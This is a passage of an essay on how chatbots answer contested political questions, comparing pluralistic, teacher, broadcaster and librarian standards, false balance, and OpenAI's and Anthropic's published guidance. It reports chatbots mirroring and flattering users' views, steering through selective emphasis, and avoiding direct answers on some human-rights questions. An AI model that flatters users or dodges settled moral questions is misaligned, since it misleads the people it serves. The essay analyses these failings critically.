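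A chatbot that gives the full range of perspectives best fits her question, and such chatbots are getting easier to build. An earlier system used a main model, others representing particular communities, and another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives by itself.

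Choosing which views to include remains difficult. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that all three versions say too little about how people come to hold and contest values. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, it treats the spread of opinion as partly a product of power and social position. The 55% might be a majority partly because its supporters own more newspapers. The paper also argues that a system shouldn't present or give weight to every preference people express, so someone has to decide which ones to leave out.

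### How adapting to the user removes the other side

If all 100 people in a representative sample told a steerable chatbot their opinion and it restated that opinion in better prose, each of them could become more articulate without meeting a single opposing argument. The chatbot would pass a test of equal treatment because it would have served all three groups equally well. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of mirroring a form of neutrality, but it is neutral only between users, since the chatbot takes the user's side within each conversation.

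People may well choose AI models that reinforce their views. Fisher and colleagues note that people tend to prefer such models, and the flattery experiments suggest the same.

Steering can also increase exposure. A student who supports affirmative action but has to oppose it in a debate can ask for the best case against it, and a chatbot that kept adding the case in favour would be less useful to her. It matters whether she chose the perspective or the chatbot guessed it. OpenAI now draws this distinction in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users may explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear.

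The rule will be hard to follow in a product that remembers people. The same edition of the Spec adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. If a student has mentioned that her family goes to church and that her brother didn't get into Harvard, a model could lean towards one side of the argument without being told to. A company could test for this by putting the same question to accounts with different histories and comparing the arguments in the answers. The answers might reasonably differ in reading level or examples, but each should include the main opposing case.

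### What teachers, broadcasters and librarians owe

Several professions answered the public's questions about politics long before chatbots did, and each developed its own rules for doing so fairly.

Under the Education Act 1996, state schools in England must take reasonable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when they bring political issues to pupils' attention. The Act also forbids promoting partisan political views in teaching. In 2007 a High Court judge considering whether schools could show Al Gore's film about climate change held that "balanced" means fair and dispassionate, which doesn't require equal time for each side.

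The Act doesn't say which questions are open. The philosopher Michael Hand (2008), in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, argued that teachers should present a question as open only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. Public disagreement isn't enough for Hand. He has argued that schools should teach as settled that gay relationships are morally acceptable, because the arguments against this fail. Hess and McAvoy put more weight on whether a policy question is being actively disputed in politics, for example in legislatures, in courts or on ballots. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy over Controversies*, wanted to give teachers more flexibility than Hand did. They defended a teacher who says which view seems stronger while giving students room to disagree.

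Hand's test protects students from hearing that a bad argument is as good as any other, but it relies on someone to judge which arguments are bad. If a chatbot company judged wrongly, its mistake would reach far more students than a teacher's. A test based on current political disputes needs less philosophical judgement, but a determined campaign could reopen a settled question just by getting it onto a ballot.

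The teacher's standard suits a private conversation in one important way, because a teacher tries to improve the student's reasoning as well as inform her. It fits badly in another way, because a chatbot may get only one message from a student. A teacher has a whole year to make up for a one-sided lesson, can see when someone hasn't understood, and can leave some of the disagreement to the rest of the class.

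British broadcasters work under a rule of "due impartiality", which the regulator Ofcom enforces. Impartiality means not favouring one side, and "due" means that the requirement depends on the subject and the programme. A broadcaster needn't give every view equal time, and may balance one programme with another in a linked series. The standard was written for organisations that reach millions of people, so it suits the scale of ChatGPT. But viewers who miss one half of a televised debate can watch it later, while a student can't see a balancing answer that the chatbot gave someone else. A chatbot therefore has to provide balance within each person's conversations, and preferably within one answer.

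Librarians try to make many views available and let the reader choose. In its Library Bill of Rights, the American Library Association asks libraries to provide material presenting all points of view on current and historical issues. Its code of ethics commits librarians to keeping readers' enquiries confidential. This commitment comes closest to what many of the young people interviewed wanted, which was to ask a question without anyone judging or reporting them.

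A chatbot can't fully copy the librarian, though, because it writes the answer itself. A librarian can hand over two books without summarising either, but a chatbot that summarises them has to decide which arguments come first and which words to use. The librarian's standard also doesn't expose a reader to other views if she borrows only books she expects to agree with. And a chatbot company that stores conversations can't promise a library's confidentiality unless it changes what it keeps.

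### False balance

False balance means presenting a weak view as if it were as credible as a strong one. In August 2017 the BBC's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who doubted the case for climate action. He said that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. The programme had evidence to check this claim against, but the presenter didn't correct him. Ofcom later found that the BBC had broken its rule on accuracy. Inviting Lawson to argue that climate policy costs too much would have been reasonable, because people who agree about the temperature record can still disagree about what to spend.

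Chatbots can make the same mistake with moral questions. Fisher and colleagues asked several models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought a direct answer was best for all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, gave a range of views on 68.8% and avoided 16.7%. GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o also labelled the answers and human checkers agreed with only about three-quarters of its labels in a small sample. Still, a student who asks whether slavery is ever acceptable should get a direct answer rather than a survey of opinion.

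In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to give each position attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. A 300-word answer that allotted space by acceptance would have given 12 words to the view that nearly everyone now holds.

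A better approach is to separate questions of evidence from questions of values. A chatbot asked whether a rent cap has reduced building in other cities should say what the studies found and how sure researchers are. Whether a city should accept less building to protect current tenants depends on values, and a position's popularity is a poor guide to whether it deserves a hearing. On such questions the chatbot could include any position that a reasonable person could defend with accurate facts, and explain each well enough for it to make sense. This wouldn't end the argument about what is reasonable, but the company would be arguing about smaller questions.

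For now, the companies decide which questions their AI treats as settled. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the latest edition. OpenAI still writes the document itself. Letting a government decide would be worse in some places, as the Chinese models' refusals suggest. A company could instead publish a list of the questions it treats as settled, with its reasons, so that users would at least know what they were disagreeing with. It could also ask panels of people with different politics to review the list.

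### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The default is still to approach questions objectively. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the old and new editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

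The 2025 edition gives more detail on contested topics. It forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Possible forms of steering include selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally explain the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental violations of human rights such as genocide, it should say clearly that they are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that neutrality on some topics will offend people who think those topics have only one moral answer, but says that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The experiments on framing suggest that an assistant with many users will shape opinion somewhat even if that is not its goal.

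Anthropic sets out its intentions in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on Claude's values. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes its aim that Claude be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy", whatever a person's politics. Without the word "rightly", Claude could most easily meet that aim by telling each side what it likes. The January 2026 text also asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer its own political opinions, as professionals who serve the public usually don't.

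The two documents would probably produce similar answers about affirmative action, though Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue. An outsider can more easily catch a model breaking a specific rule, but a model with good judgement might do better on a question that no rule covers, such as one where half the dispute is about facts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Both companies say their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

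An AI's defaults for ordinary explanations affect far more people than any rule on voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that users asked for voting advice in only about 0.01% of American conversations.

Teenagers' political questions get little separate attention. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put safety first, encourage offline relationships, and call for extra care over self-harm, sexual roleplay, eating disorders, drugs and several other subjects, but not politics. The rest of the Spec still applies to teenagers, so a 16-year-old should get the same objective default as an adult. If OpenAI can't tell how old someone is, it plans to treat them as under 18. Claude's consumer service doesn't admit 16-year-olds.

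### One question under four standards

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that she thinks affirmative action in college admissions is unfair and asks whether she is right. Any competent answer should mention that the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. The rest of the answer would depend on whether the chatbot aimed for neutrality, pluralism or exposure to other views.

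| Standard | What she would hear | What she wouldn't hear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | A question about what she means by "unfair", then the best case on each side and a request to answer the one she rejects | A verdict, or what her classmates think |
| Broadcaster | The main positions, with more time for those that matter most in the public debate | Much about unusual positions, or any challenge to her own reasoning |
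| Librarian | Where to find the Court's majority and dissenting opinions, and essays from several viewpoints | A summary, or help in weighing the arguments |
| Adapting to her view | A stronger version of her own case, perhaps that colleges should judge applicants as individuals | Why anyone disagrees |

The teacher's version would probably teach the student most, but if she leaves after the opening question, she will have heard nothing about affirmative action. The chatbot could reduce that risk by giving both cases before asking its question. The librarian's version takes the most effort, and a student who wanted a quick answer might read neither opinion. If she did read both, she would know the arguments in the judges' own words, which the other three versions don't offer.

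The broadcaster's version depends heavily on how the editor weighs the debate. After the ruling, an editor might spend most of the airtime on what colleges may still lawfully do, and little on whether the old policy was fair, which was her question. The editor might also leave out the proposal to use family income if few politicians were arguing for it that week.

OpenAI's 2025 edition contains sample answers to a similar question. One says that proponents see affirmative action as a way to level the playing field for historically disadvantaged groups, and that critics see favouring people by group identity as discrimination. It then asks for the user's opinion. This answer treats both sides equally but tells her almost nothing about either. It doesn't mention family income or help her tell which parts of the dispute depend on evidence, such as what happened to enrolment in states that banned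 the practice.

Of the four, only adapting to her view fails her outright, because she asked whether she was right. If she had asked for help with a speech against affirmative action, the same answer would have been appropriate, perhaps with a sentence on the objection she was most likely to face.

### Sending the user to people who disagree

Even the best of these answers gives her arguments without the people who believe them. Mutz's evidence suggests that exposure to opposing views works partly through knowing people who hold them. A chatbot can't give her a classmate who thinks affirmative action got his sister a fair chance, but it could suggest that she find one.

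The companies' documents give some support for this. OpenAI's 2025 edition tells the model to support the user's connection to the wider world and forbids relationships that undermine the desire for human contact. Its examples concern loneliness and romance, but applying the idea to politics would be a small extension, particularly as the company's principles for teenagers already encourage offline relationships. The *Synthetic Contact* experiments also suggest that practising with a chatbot can make people slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent.

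Some students would be right to ignore a chatbot's suggestion that they talk to other people. The bisexual Muslim boy in Liem's interviews turned to ChatGPT partly because he expected a backlash from the people around him, and a chatbot that sent him back to them could do harm. The chatbot can't tell from one message whether a parent would argue with him or throw him out. Many users also want a quick explanation and would find it tiresome to be told every time to talk to a person. And if a school has stopped discussing a subject, telling a student to raise it in class may get a teacher into trouble.

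A sensible rule would separate public policy from private life. When a user is discussing affirmative action or rent caps, the chatbot could suggest once that she ask someone who disagrees with her what would change that person's mind, and drop the matter if she isn't interested. When she is discussing her own sexuality, gender or faith, it should first ask whether there is anyone she trusts, and mention a confidential service if there isn't. It shouldn't introduce a minor to strangers in either case. A company could test whether the suggestion works by showing it to a random half of consenting adult users and asking both halves a week later whether they had talked to someone who disagreed, and how it went.
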